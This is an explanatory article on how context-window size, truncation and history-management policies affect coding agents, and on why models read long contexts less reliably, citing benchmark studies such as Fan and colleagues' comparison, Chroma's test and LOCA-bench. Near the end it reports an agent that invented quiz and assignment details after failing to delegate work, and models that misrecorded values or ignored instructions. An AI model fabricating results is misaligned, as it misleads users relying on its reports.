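OpenAI's *Conversation state* warns that output past the window's limit may be cut off. A request that is already too long fails with an error by default, according to a passage from OpenAI's API reference in *Documentation issues*, a post on the company's developer forum. Developers can instead choose automatic truncation, which drops earlier items until the rest fits. According to that passage, the items are dropped from the middle of the conversation, but newer wording in another forum post, *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, says they are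 dropped from the beginning, which in an agent's run may include the user's request. The second post also complains that the setting cut any history over about 75,000 tokens to about 72,000, far below the models' limits.

After an error, sending the same history again produces the same error. A harness that can't shorten the history has to end the run.

Such a run usually fails even if the agent has found the bug, because a benchmark like SWE-bench runs its tests on the files as the agent left them. In the invoice example, suppose the window runs out at call 34. The agent has read all three files and identified the faulty line, but invoice.py still contains the fixed rate, so the tests fail.

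A run that stops early can still pass if the agent has already written the fix. The 2026 revision of *Can Coding Agents Migrate to Post-Quantum Cryptography?* (2025) includes runs that stopped early and passed, and others that stopped early and failed. Agents had to rewrite a small file-signing program to use signatures designed to withstand quantum computers, and the researchers ran 40 checks on whatever code each agent left behind. With Qwen3.8 and a window of about 128,000 tokens, 36 of 40 attempts passed every check. With a window of about 32,000 tokens and no other change, only four did.

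At the smaller size, 21 attempts ended with a context error. The other 19 ended after repeated replies that the harness could not interpret. In nine of those 19, the last three replies all reached the output limit while the model was still reasoning and had not yet written a command. No agent at the smaller size submitted its work, compared with 27 of 40 at the larger size. The four that passed at the smaller size had finished a correct program before the window limit ended their attempts.

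A large window did not help every model. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning completed none of its 40 attempts, although its longest input, 78,455 tokens, fit within its 131,072-token window.

### Four windows and five policies

Fan and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of window sizes. They tested four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Nvidia's Nemotron-3 in three sizes (30, 120 and 550 billion parameters) and Mistral-Medium-3.5 (128 billion). Each model attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.1 with windows of 32,000, 64,000, 96,000 and 128,000 tokens. The harness, tools and 300-step limit stayed the same, and only the policy for handling the history varied.

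| Policy | What the harness does as the history grows |
|---|---|
| No management | Ends the run when the history no longer fits |
| Masking | Replaces older tool results with placeholders at 85% of the usable window |
| Masking with recall | Does the same, but stores the originals and gives the model a tool to fetch them |
| Summary | Has the model summarise the oldest part of the history at 85% |
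| Full policy | Masks with recall at 60%, and summarises if the history still exceeds 85% |

With a usable window of 100,000 tokens, the full policy starts masking at 60,000. Masking needs no extra model call. If the history still reaches 85,000 tokens after masking, the model summarizes the oldest part under fixed headings such as the goal, the files touched, errors and their fixes, and the next step.

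The harness always keeps the system prompt, the task and the most recent turns word for word. The recent turns can take up to 30% of the usable window, and the harness keeps at least two of them. A placeholder replaces each missing result, with the result's length and a suggestion to read the file or run the command again.

### Overflow and success rates

Without context management, an average of 78.7% of SWE-bench runs overflowed a 32,000-token window, and 8.7% overflowed a 128,000-token window. On Terminal-Bench, the rate fell from 61.0% to 12.1% between the same two window sizes. Under the four management policies, no run overflowed at any window size.

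The table shows the share of tasks solved, averaged over the four models. The "managed" columns are also averaged over the four management policies. Gains are in percentage points and were calculated before rounding.

| Window | SWE-bench, unmanaged | SWE-bench, managed | Gain | Terminal-Bench, unmanaged | Terminal-Bench, managed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 10.0% | 45.6% | 35.7 | 18.8% | 28.3% | 9.5 |
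| 64,000 | 34.3% | 50.2% | 15.9 | 23.0% | 30.5% | 7.5 |
| 96,000 | 45.2% | 50.7% | 5.5 | 24.7% | 29.6% | 4.8 |
| 128,000 | 48.1% | 50.8% | 2.7 | 26.7% | 29.5% | 2.8 |

Success depends heavily on window size when agents don't manage their context. When they shorten their history, increasing the window from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens adds about five points on SWE-bench and one on Terminal-Bench, even though most runs were too long for the smaller window. Nearly all of the SWE-bench gain comes from the step to 64,000. These results count against the strong form of the claim, at least for tasks like these.

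The four management policies solved similar numbers of tasks, and none was consistently the best. They differed more in cost. For Nemotron-3 550B on SWE-bench with a 32,000-token window, masking alone cost $2.57 per task and the full policy cost $1.45. With masking alone, the context grew until it nearly filled the window, while the full policy kept it well below that limit. Across all models and both benchmarks, the full policy had the lowest average cost at every window size.

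These costs are based on one input price per model, with no discount for cached text, so the ranking may differ at a provider that offers that discount.

### Two kinds of loss in one model

These results for Nemotron-3 550B on SWE-bench Verified show how much overflow lowers the score, and how much a small window lowers it even when the harness manages the window. The last column compares each managed result with the 65.8% that the model reached under the full policy at 128,000 tokens.

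| Window | No management | Full policy | Points recovered | Points still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 6.4% | 55.6% | 49.2 | 10.2 |
| 64,000 | 29.4% | 63.4% | 34.0 | 2.4 |
| 96,000 | 51.0% | 66.8% | 15.8 | none |
| 128,000 | 59.8% | 65.8% | 6.0 | – |

With a 32,000-token window and no context management, the model solved 32 of the 500 tasks. With the full policy at the same window size it solved 278, and with the full policy and the largest window it solved 329. So about five sixths of the loss at 32,000 tokens came from runs that ended because the window was full. The remaining 51 tasks were lost because the model worked with less of the history, and this loss shrank to 12 tasks at 64,000 tokens. The one-point difference between 96,000 and 128,000 tokens is probably noise, since the researchers ran each setting only once.

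The weak form of the claim could plausibly explain the remaining loss. With a 32,000-token window, the harness can keep at most 9,600 tokens of recent turns word for word, which is little more than the size of the four files in the simulated bug fix. An agent that needs more code than that at one time must work partly from placeholders and summaries. Fan and colleagues did not test this explanation. For the other three models, the remaining loss at 32,000 tokens was between 1.8 and 4.8 points.

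Without context management, the largest Nemotron model (550B) solved fewer tasks with a 32,000-token window than the smallest (30B), which solved 9.4%. The likely cause is that the larger model works more thoroughly and takes more turns, so a full window is more likely to cut it off before it finishes. With a 128,000-token window and no management, its median SWE-bench run lasted 70 turns, compared with 39 for the smaller model.

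### Where the runs stop

To see what agents were doing when their runs ended, Fan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each SWE-bench turn by its purpose: finding the relevant code, reproducing the bug, fixing it, testing the fix, or something else. About 94% of its labels matched those of human annotators on a sample of runs from both benchmarks.

With a 32,000-token window and no context management, the median run ended after 20 to 30 turns, depending on the model. Most runs ended while the agent was still looking for the relevant code, and few got as far as testing a fix. Under the management policies, the median rose to about 50 to 180 turns, and many more runs reached testing. At the same point in a run, managed and unmanaged agents divided their time in much the same way. Management therefore mainly let the agents work longer and did little to change how they worked.

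At 128,000 tokens, the policies made little difference to how long runs lasted or where they failed. Only about 2% of the 550B model's runs ended without an edit. In about 60% of its failures, with or without management, the agent found the right lines but wrote a wrong fix, so a larger window would probably not have helped much with those.

### Fetching masked results

The recall tool, which let agents retrieve masked text exactly, made no measurable difference, even though it should remove the main drawback of masking. In 32 matched comparisons, masking with recall did better than plain masking in 15, worse in 14 and equally well in three. On average it was 0.36 points worse.

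The models hardly used the tool. In 36 of the 64 settings that offered it, no model called it. Average use fell from 0.54 calls per task at 32,000 tokens to 0.007 at 128,000. The smallest model made most of the calls. On Terminal-Bench at 32,000 tokens, it averaged 4.3 calls per task and solved 7.9% of the tasks, compared with 11.2% with plain masking.

This doesn't show that agents never need old results. The placeholder suggested rereading the file or rerunning the command as an alternative, and the tool's description said this was often enough. Recall would matter more for results the agent can't reproduce, which may be rare in bug-fixing tasks.

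### Tests below 32,000 and above 128,000 tokens

Fan and colleagues' study tests windows only up to 128,000 tokens, so it leaves open what happens with larger ones. It includes no closed models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and most of its tasks involve fixing a single issue in a Python project. Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so many of the differences measured on it are too small to be statistically significant.

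In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) tested smaller and larger windows. One version of the harness kept the full history and stopped when the window was full. The other shortened older tool results once the context reached half the window, but kept the latest four complete. It also interrupted agents that repeated failing commands. The open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B attempted the same 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks with each version.

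| Window | Solved with full history | Solved with shortened history |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

At 262,144 tokens, fewer than 1% of runs reached the limit and the two versions were equal. At 20,480, shortening recovered about half of the lost tasks, but the agent still solved 29 fewer than with the large window. That is 17 points, a larger remaining loss than in any of Fan and colleagues' models at 32,000 tokens. (Lewis ran the three window sizes one after another and gave each task a single attempt, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than those between rows.)

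A small window hurts performance more on tasks that require a lot of reading. Lewis picked 316 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, because the agent had read a lot of text on them before its first change to the code. With a window of 49,152 tokens, the agent solved 31 tasks with the full history and 72 with a shortened one. With 262,144 tokens, it solved 101 and 99, respectively. Even with shortening, the agent solved 27 fewer tasks with the smaller window. Lewis also estimated how much an agent could read before half the runs filled the window without an edit. Shortening more than doubled that amount on each of the three benchmarks, but some tasks required even more reading.

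The window was not the main obstacle on the third benchmark, FeatureBench, which tests building features. At 262,144 tokens, each version solved only five of 183 tasks, compared with two and three at 47,104. However, the share of required tests that the agent's code passed rose with the window, from 11% to 24% with the full history and from 20% to 31% with shortening.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCompact*, trained an agent to decide when to compact its context. The agent improved with a 16,000-token window and with a 256,000-token window that no run filled. The second result suggests that compaction may help for reasons other than preventing overflow, but the training also covered coding, which may explain part of the gain.

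### 200,000 tokens against a million

*CTXAgent* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of the window sizes that current products offer. The researchers ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol on the same three sessions, with the window set to 200,000 tokens and then to a million. Each session had 101 to 115 user turns and resembled a user giving an agent one job after another in a single chat. It mixed 34 short programming exercises with six or seven scientific problems whose later steps used functions from earlier ones. The researchers also planted facts and instructions, then checked later whether the agent still remembered the facts and followed the instructions.

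| Harness and window | Checks passed | Cost per session | Largest context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, 200,000 | 97.8% | $7.31 | 169,000 |
| Claude Code, 1 million | 97.5% | $14.34 | 688,000 |
| Codex, 200,000 | 96.5% | $4.33 | 144,000 |
| Codex, 1 million | 95.0% | $5.61 | 295,000 |

The larger window did not improve success, but it nearly doubled the cost for Claude Code and added 30% for Codex. With the smaller window, the harnesses compacted once or twice per session, and the agents still recalled every planted fact. With the larger window, the harnesses never compacted, and two of the three Codex sessions grew past 272,000 tokens, where OpenAI's higher rates begin. Two of the Claude Code sessions grew about twice as fast as usual, for reasons that Busch and colleagues do not explain.

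A longer session of 212 turns produced about 1.5 million tokens of history, more than even a million-token window can hold. With a 200,000-token window, Claude Code compacted the history five times and passed 98.1% of the checks.

These results are good evidence that a 200,000-token window is enough for a long chat made up of separate small jobs, but weaker evidence about harder work. Three sessions per setting are too few to reveal a small difference, and strong models solve nearly all of the exercises, which leaves little room for a larger window to help. Old history also matters less when jobs are independent than in a single large project, where the agent may need to remember why it rejected a design hours earlier.

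No published test appears to compare window sizes on a project that lasts several days, or on a series of features that build on each other. Saha's Apache Camel runs used a more realistic task, but covered only one feature and one window size.

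## Why do models read long contexts less reliably?

Claude Code and Codex passed no more checks with a million-token window, which kept their whole history in context, than with a 200,000-token window. This may be partly because models don't use every part of a long context equally well. Their reliability tends to fall as the context grows, even when the window is far from full, an effect called context degradation or "context rot". Most of the evidence for it comes from tests that give a model one long prompt and ask one question about it.

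### Finding one sentence in a long text

The simplest test of this kind is the needle in a haystack, which Gregory Kamradt published in 2023. The tester hides an unrelated fact (the needle) in a long document and asks the model about it. The question usually repeats words from the needle, so the model only has to match those words to find it, and recent models score almost perfectly.

*Lost in the Middle*, also from 2023, examined how the position of relevant text in the context affects models. According to Greyling's summary in *LLM Context Rot*, models did best when the text was at the beginning or end and considerably worse when it was in the middle, even if they were built for long contexts.

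NoLiMa (2025), short for "no literal matching", is harder because the question and the needle share almost no words. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the needle is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. Bug reports pose a similar problem because users describe what went wrong on the screen and rarely know the names in the code.

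Small models do badly on NoLiMa. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B answered 36.7% of the questions correctly with about 4,000 tokens of text and 17.2% with 32,000. Qwen3-4B fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. On an easier question-answering task in the same paper, Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 86.4% to 77.0% over the same range. However, *Context Rot* (Chroma, 2025) reports that 72.4% of NoLiMa's questions require outside knowledge, such as which city an opera house is in, so the benchmark tests that knowledge as well as the ability to find information in the text.

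### Chroma's test of 18 models

Chroma, which makes a database for finding relevant text, published its study in July 2025. The study tested 18 models, including versions of Claude 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. Most of the experiments were variations on the needle test, with eight input lengths and eleven positions for the needle. Every model became less reliable as the input grew.

In one experiment, the researchers wrote eight needles for the same question, some close to its wording and some only loosely related. The better models found even the loosely related needles in short inputs, but their accuracy fell as the inputs grew, and it fell faster for the loosely related ones. The question and needle stayed the same, so the added text must have caused the drop. The needle's position made no notable difference, which suggests that the effect in *Lost in the Middle* depends on the model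 or the task.

The experiment closest to an agent's situation used 306 questions about past chats between a user and an assistant. Models answered each question twice, once with the full chat history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All of them did much better with the short version. Thinking helped with both versions but did not eliminate the gap. The Claude models had the largest gap, mainly because they declined to answer when unsure. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, replied that the chat did not give the dates of two events, although it did.

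This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because a model given the full history has to find the relevant parts as well as reason about them. That distinction matters less for an agent, which has to do both.

Models found the needle more easily when the researchers shuffled the surrounding sentences than when they left them in order. Chroma offers no mechanism for this or for the general decline. Greyling also points out that Chroma benefits if people believe long contexts work badly, because its product helps developers send shorter ones. But Chroma published its code, and the other studies below also found declines with length, although they disagree about the cause.

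### Attention spread over more tokens

The most common explanation starts with how a model divides its attention. Each earlier token gets a score s, and a function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

share of token i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

Suppose the one relevant token has a score of 8 and every irrelevant token has a score of 0. The relevant token then contributes exp(8), or about 2,981, to the sum, and each irrelevant token contributes 1. A near-copy of the relevant token with a score of 7 contributes about 1,097.

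| Other tokens in the context | Share of the relevant token |
|---|---|
| 1,000 irrelevant | 75% |
| 10,000 irrelevant | 23% |
| 100,000 irrelevant | 3% |
| 1,000 irrelevant and 3 near-copies | 41% |

Three near-copies take as much attention as 3,290 irrelevant tokens.

Gu (2026) proves in *Long Context, Less Focus* that, under two conditions, the relevant tokens' share of attention shrinks towards zero roughly in proportion to 1/n as the context length n grows. The number of relevant tokens must be fixed, and the scores of relevant and irrelevant tokens must each come from a fixed distribution.

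The theorem is correct, but it doesn't establish how accurate a model will be at 100,000 or a million tokens, which depends on how far apart the scores are. In the example above, the relevant token's share drops to one half at about 3,000 irrelevant tokens. With a score of 14 instead of 8, it drops to one half only at about 1.2 million. Models also have many attention heads, which score the same tokens differently, and many layers, so a later layer can amplify a signal that got a small share in an earlier one. Gu's proof that accuracy must fall assumes a single head and a prediction that depends on the context only through that head's output.

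In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) measured both attention and accuracy in five small open models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the code. Liu surrounded the statement with random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence. Qwen2.5-1.5B still answered 96–100% of the questions correctly at up to 32,000 tokens, so neutral text barely reduced its accuracy.

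In the same model, errors stayed rare until the statement's share of attention in the relevant heads fell to about 35%, roughly half its share in a short prompt, and rose steeply below that. Across all five models, the share of attention explained 35–58% of the variation in how much probability the model lost on the correct answer, while prompt length explained 2–8%. This is a correlation, because Liu did not change the attention directly to see whether accuracy followed. But it fits the idea that a falling share causes errors once it falls far enough, and that length alone is a poor guide to when that happens.

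### Text that resembles the answer

When Liu replaced the neutral text with statements in the same format, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Nearly all of the drop came from statements that gave a different code for the same key, such as a second code for the river.

Part of this loss is unavoidable, so it is weaker evidence for competition than it looks. As Liu describes the task, the model has no way to know which of the two codes is right, so even a perfect reader would have to guess and would give the correct code half of its former probability. With one rival statement, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave it about a quarter. With five rivals, a perfect reader would give it a sixth, and the model gave it about 1/26. The model did worse than the ambiguity requires, but ambiguity may account for around half of the loss on Liu's logarithmic scale. Statements with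 the same format but a different key barely hurt, at least up to about 2,000 tokens, the only lengths at which Liu could separate the two.

Chroma's test with distractors is fairer because the question has a single right answer. One question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate. The needle gave the advice to write every week, and one distractor attributed different advice to a college professor. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the effect grew with the length of the input. GPT models were the most likely to answer confidently with a distractor, while Claude models more often responded that they could not find the answer.

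Of the four proposed causes, this one has the best support, because it appears in both very small models and the leading models of 2025. It is also directly relevant to coding agents, whose histories may contain outdated copies of edited files, along with tests, documentation and similar modules, with many lines that nearly match the one the agent needs. The order of a file's copies usually shows which is current, so the agent has an easier task than Liu's models did.

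### Position encodings stretched beyond training

A model needs information about the order of its tokens. Many models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates each token's vector by an angle that depends on the token's position. The attention score between two tokens then depends partly on how far apart they are.

A model trained on texts of up to 32,000 tokens never processes two tokens that are 100,000 positions apart during training. Developers can extend the window by rescaling the positions so that longer distances more closely resemble those in the training texts. Chroma used one such method, YaRN, to extend the Qwen models' window from 32,768 to 131,072 tokens.

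The evidence that stretching causes errors is mostly indirect. Query-guided modulation, which changes the position encoding according to the question, raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on NoLiMa from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000 tokens. But the score rose by more points at 4,000 tokens, from 36.7% to 56.5%, where no stretching is involved, so the method probably works by directing attention to text that matters for the question. LLMLingua-2, which shortens the text instead, scored below the unmodified model at every length. It is also hard to tell whether stretching causes weaknesses in current commercial models, because their makers don't disclose how they extend the window.

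### Few long examples in training

Even within the training length, long distances between tokens are rare. A text of 10,000 tokens contains 9,900 pairs of tokens that are 100 positions apart, but only 100 pairs that are 9,900 positions apart. Most texts are also much shorter than the window, so the model gets little training in connecting a question to something far back.

STRING, a method for extending the useful context, gives distant text position numbers that were common in training. On the NoLiMa benchmark, it improved Qwen2.5-7B by 1.3 points at 4,000 tokens and 9.5 at 32,000, which fits the explanation that models read distant text less reliably because its position numbers were rare in training. The results for Qwen3-4B fit less well, since its gain was largest at 8,000 tokens and only 3.9 points at 32,000.

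Training can also change where a model's attention goes. *FocuSFT* (2026) compares standard fine-tuning (further training on examples of a particular kind) with a version meant to counter diluted attention. With standard fine-tuning, the model gave 6.5% of its attention to tool results, 7.0% to the system and user prompts, and roughly 30% to an "attention sink", a few tokens at the start that attract attention whatever they contain. With the new method, tool results got 14.3% and the prompts 27.0%. These results make the shortage of good long examples a plausible cause of less reliable reading, but a direct test would have to train otherwise identical models on different amounts of long text.

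### Does length do harm by itself?

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of length in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They put the facts of a short problem at the start of the prompt, the question at the end, and filler in between. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy on them dropped by 24.2%.

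The researchers then replaced the filler with whitespace, and accuracy still fell. Finally, they masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the facts and the question, although these kept their distant positions. (This is attention masking, which is different from a harness replacing tool results.) At 30,000 masked tokens, Llama and Mistral-7B each lost at least 7.9 points on each of the four tasks.

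Liu repeated the masking and got a similar drop on MMLU, the multiple-choice test that Du and colleagues used. But in the secret-code task, masking 32,000 tokens of filler lowered the score by 46 points, while the same filler caused no drop when it was left unmasked. Liu attributes this to the huge gap that masking leaves in the positions, which doesn't occur in training. Whitespace filler can also lower scores. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% on MMLU without filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text, and 36.0% with about 4,000 tokens of whitespace.

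The title of Du and colleagues' paper is stronger than its evidence, because their experiments may mostly measure how models react to strange input. But Liu tested visible neutral text on MMLU only up to 4,096 tokens, so length could still hurt reasoning in longer prompts.

Larger models lost less accuracy in most of Du and colleagues' tests. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace, GPT-4o lost 1.0 point on MMLU and Gemini 2.0 lost 3.9, but the Claude model lost 67.6. The team also improved accuracy by having the model copy out the relevant facts and then answer from the copy alone. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral's score on maths word problems from 35.5% to 66.7%.

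### Newer models, up to a million tokens

Gu tested more recent models in early 2026, with contexts of 1,000 to 256,000 tokens. Each context described a fictional user's preferences and mixed in private details such as phone numbers. In one task, the model had to choose the reply that best suited the user from five options, four of them deliberately flawed.

| Model | 1,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
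|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 76.8% | 58.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.1% | 57.0% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.4% | 58.9% | 49.0% |

A second task asked the model to count and classify the private details, and GPT-5.2's score fell from 63.2% to 53.8%. That task probably gets harder with length, because the process that lengthened the contexts also added private details at every round. The longest contexts have only 156 test cases each, so differences of a few points mean little. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better at 64,000 tokens (63.6%) than at 32,000. But all three models fell by 17 to 21 points between the shortest and longest contexts, which is too much to be noise.

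Two other tests go up to a million tokens. In MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution), the model reads a long conversation with several nearly identical requests and must reproduce the reply to a particular one, such as the third. The eight-needle version has eight such requests. In GraphWalks, the model reads a list of connections between points, which are named by strings of random characters. It must either follow the connections outwards from a starting point (breadth-first search, BFS) or find the points that lead directly to a given one ("parents"). GraphWalks uses F1 scores, which penalize both missing and wrong points.

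| Test and length | Newer model | Older model |
|---|---|---|
| MRCR, 256,000–512,000 | GPT-6 Astra: 100.0% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 91.5% |
| MRCR, 512,000–1 million | GPT-6 Astra: 96.3% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 73.8% |
| GraphWalks BFS, 256,000 | Claude Mythos 5: 91.1 | Claude Opus 4.8: 85.9 |
| GraphWalks BFS, 1 million | Claude Mythos 5: 79.4 | Claude Opus 4.8: 68.1 |
| GraphWalks parents, 1 million | Claude Mythos 5: 97.5 | Claude Opus 4.8: 83.3 |

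The MRCR scores come from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, which leaves the Claude and Gemini columns blank. The GraphWalks scores are Anthropic's, as reported by Agentpedia, a website for developers. The two sets therefore can't be used to rank the companies against each other. Both models also already have successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2. LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k* compares companies, but with older models. Claude Mythos Preview scored 80.0%, Claude Opus 4.6 61.5% and GPT-5.5 45.4%.

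Willison suggests that OpenAI may have overcome one of the lasting problems with long contexts. That seems right for finding one passage among near-copies, which troubled the models of 2025. GPT-6 Astra makes almost no mistakes on MRCR, which tests this skill, so attention dilution sets no hard limit at these lengths. Models still have more trouble combining many pieces of a long text. On the BFS task, Claude Mythos 5 lost almost 12 points between 256,000 and a million tokens. Some of that loss may come from the task itself, since a longer prompt means a larger graph to search.

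### Tests with source code

Du and colleagues' experiments included HumanEval, a set of short Python functions that the model writes from a description. Without filler, Llama solved 57.3% of them. It lost 19.4 points with 30,000 tokens of whitespace and 50 points with the same amount of masked text. GPT-4o lost only 3.1 points and Gemini 2.0 lost 1.8, both with whitespace. (The paper's figures for Claude on HumanEval are identical to those on a simple addition task, so one set is probably a copying error.)

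HumanEval is a poor stand-in for a codebase because the function description was the only code-related text in the prompt. The filler was essays, whitespace or nothing visible. The prompts were also short by an agent's standards, since seven in eight of the SWE-bench runs that Shum and colleagues measured were longer than 32,000 tokens.

Latent List, a test from Google DeepMind researchers that Chroma describes, is a little closer to an agent's work. The model has to follow a fixed number of operations on a Python list while the tester adds irrelevant code. Extra operations that cancel each other out lowered scores more than extra print statements did. An agent that tries a change and then reverts it leaves similar text in its history.

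### From one prompt to an agent

In all of these tests, the researchers choose the context and always include the answer, whereas an agent chooses what to read. An agent may fail because it never opened the right file, which a needle test can't detect. It may also reopen a file just before editing it, which puts a fresh copy at the end of the context. A model that reads long prompts badly can therefore still do well as an agent if it rereads often enough.

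An agent also writes part of its own context. If it wrongly decides at tool call 10 that the bug is in the tax calculation, that idea stays in the history and may act as a distractor for the rest of the run. Researchers insert the distractors in their tests, so the tests don't measure how easily a model drops its own wrong ideas.

A long chain of tool calls also gives a model more chances to misread its context. A model that reads its context correctly 99% of the time would get through 100 calls without a misreading only 37% of the time, if the errors were independent. Many of those errors would do no harm, because a failed edit or test would reveal them, so we can't work out an agent's success rate from its score on one prompt.

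When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the model stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks and improves its work by using its own notes. Millions of tokens are several times what the model's context window can hold, so the claim is about a model working with a harness and a memory. In Anthropic's example, the card game *Slay the Spire*, keeping notes in files improved the model's play three times as much as it improved Claude Opus 4.8's.

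## Do agents get worse as the history grows?

Single-prompt tests don't answer this question, and whole runs are hard to interpret. This is because runs with long histories are often on hard tasks, and the agent has had more time to make mistakes that it must then work around.

### Hard tasks and earlier mistakes

Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, ran a simple agent on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. GPT-5-nano and DeepSeek-R1-0528 each solved about 30%, and their failed runs used more tokens than their successful ones. Raju and colleagues say they can't tell whether this reflects context degradation or harder bugs taking longer and failing more often. The runs also generally stayed under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, which is short for an agent.

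Majgaonkar and colleagues (2025) likewise found that failed coding runs were longer, although the agent had already identified the right file in 72–81% of the failures. *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (2026), which cites these figures, concludes that the runs were longer because the agents repeated earlier work. The extra length may also have come from repeated attempts at a fix the model couldn't work out.

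A fair test keeps the task fixed, varies the length of the history and repeats the run at each length. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one run at each length can't distinguish an effect of length from ordinary variation between runs.

### LOCA-bench: one task in seven sizes

Zeng, Huang and He (2026) came closer to such a test in *LOCA-bench*. They adapted 15 office and data tasks from an existing benchmark and varied the amount of data around each task while keeping the instructions the same. In one task, the agent has to find every final exam mentioned in emails and in Canvas, a course-management system, and enter them in a spreadsheet. A larger version has more courses, announcements and emails.

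The size of an environment is the number of tokens in all the tool results an agent would need to read, and it ranges from 8,000 to 256,000. Each task has five random versions, which gives 75 samples per size and 525 in total. The agent works on local imitations of services such as Google Calendar and the online-shop software WooCommerce. A script then checks the final state, and a single error fails the task.

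The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by agents that received their full history at every call. Sizes and windows are in thousands of tokens.

| Model | Window | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 45.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium effort) | 400 | 72.0 | 70.7 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 44.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
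| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050 | 64.0 | 57.3 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 130 | 78.7 | 80.0 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 16.0 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 200 | 69.3 | 62.7 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 22.7 | 20.0 | 5.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 200 | 76.0 | 69.3 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 14.7 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 260 | 74.7 | 56.0 | 38.7 | 25.3 | 13.3 | 8.0 | 2.7 |

With 75 samples, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 points, so many differences between neighbouring cells are uncertain. But every model's score falls by at least 46 points from the smallest size to the largest, which is far too much to be noise.

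### Four kinds of failure

Zeng, Huang and He read the records of the runs and describe four failures that were rare in small environments:

- Weaker reasoning across sources. In the exam task, a model ignored the exams announced by email and never looked up the course identifiers, so its schedule was incomplete.
- Forgotten instructions. The task said to record results in the format of an existing file and not to change the column names. The model didn't open the file and made up its own columns.
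- Stopping the search early. A model looking for certain products in an online shop fetched the first 100, found no match and stopped. The shop had more than 200 products.
- Misreported values. A model correctly read a machine's vibration as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46.

These examples don't show how common each failure was, but there is broader evidence for early stopping. The number of tool calls and the length of the runs rose with the size of the environment up to about 96,000 tokens, then levelled off, although the amount left to read kept growing. Gemini 3 Flash's runs at the 128,000-token size averaged 101,000 tokens, less than the environment itself. Models that retrieved more text also tended to solve more tasks.

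### Remedies at 128,000 tokens

The researchers then tried six remedies at the 128,000 size. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Remedy | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 21.3 | 10.7 |
| Removing half of the old tool calls and results | 40.0 | 24.0 | 12.0 |
| Removing old thinking | 37.3 | 28.0 | 12.0 |
| Compaction | 36.0 | 24.0 | 13.3 |
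| Telling the model its remaining budget | 41.3 | 33.3 | 4.0 |
| Letting the model keep notes in files | 44.0 | 30.7 | 8.0 |
| Letting the model call tools from code | 49.3 | 30.7 | 24.0 |

When a model calls tools from code, it writes a program that fetches and processes the data and returns only the result. In a shop task, for example, the program can go through every page of products without adding any of them to the context. This was the only remedy that clearly helped all three models. It raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 34.0% to 40.0%, or to 49.3% with Anthropic's own version of the feature.

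The three ways of shortening the history got a weak test, because many runs with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash probably never triggered them. For these models, shortening started only when the context passed 200,000 tokens, but runs without any shortening averaged 141,000 and 101,000 tokens respectively.

Claude Opus 4.5 did worse, at 26.7%, in Anthropic's Claude Agent harness, which includes compaction and subagents. On some Canvas tasks, the model launched many subagents without the tools they needed, then had to do the work itself and eventually invented some of the quiz and assignment details. The drop is only five or six runs out of 75, so it is weak evidence against the harness in general. *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (Xu, Li and Zhang, 2026) reports the opposite result for Gemini 3 Flash, which solved 22.7% of the same tasks in a simple loop and 42.7% in Claude Code.

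### More items and lost text

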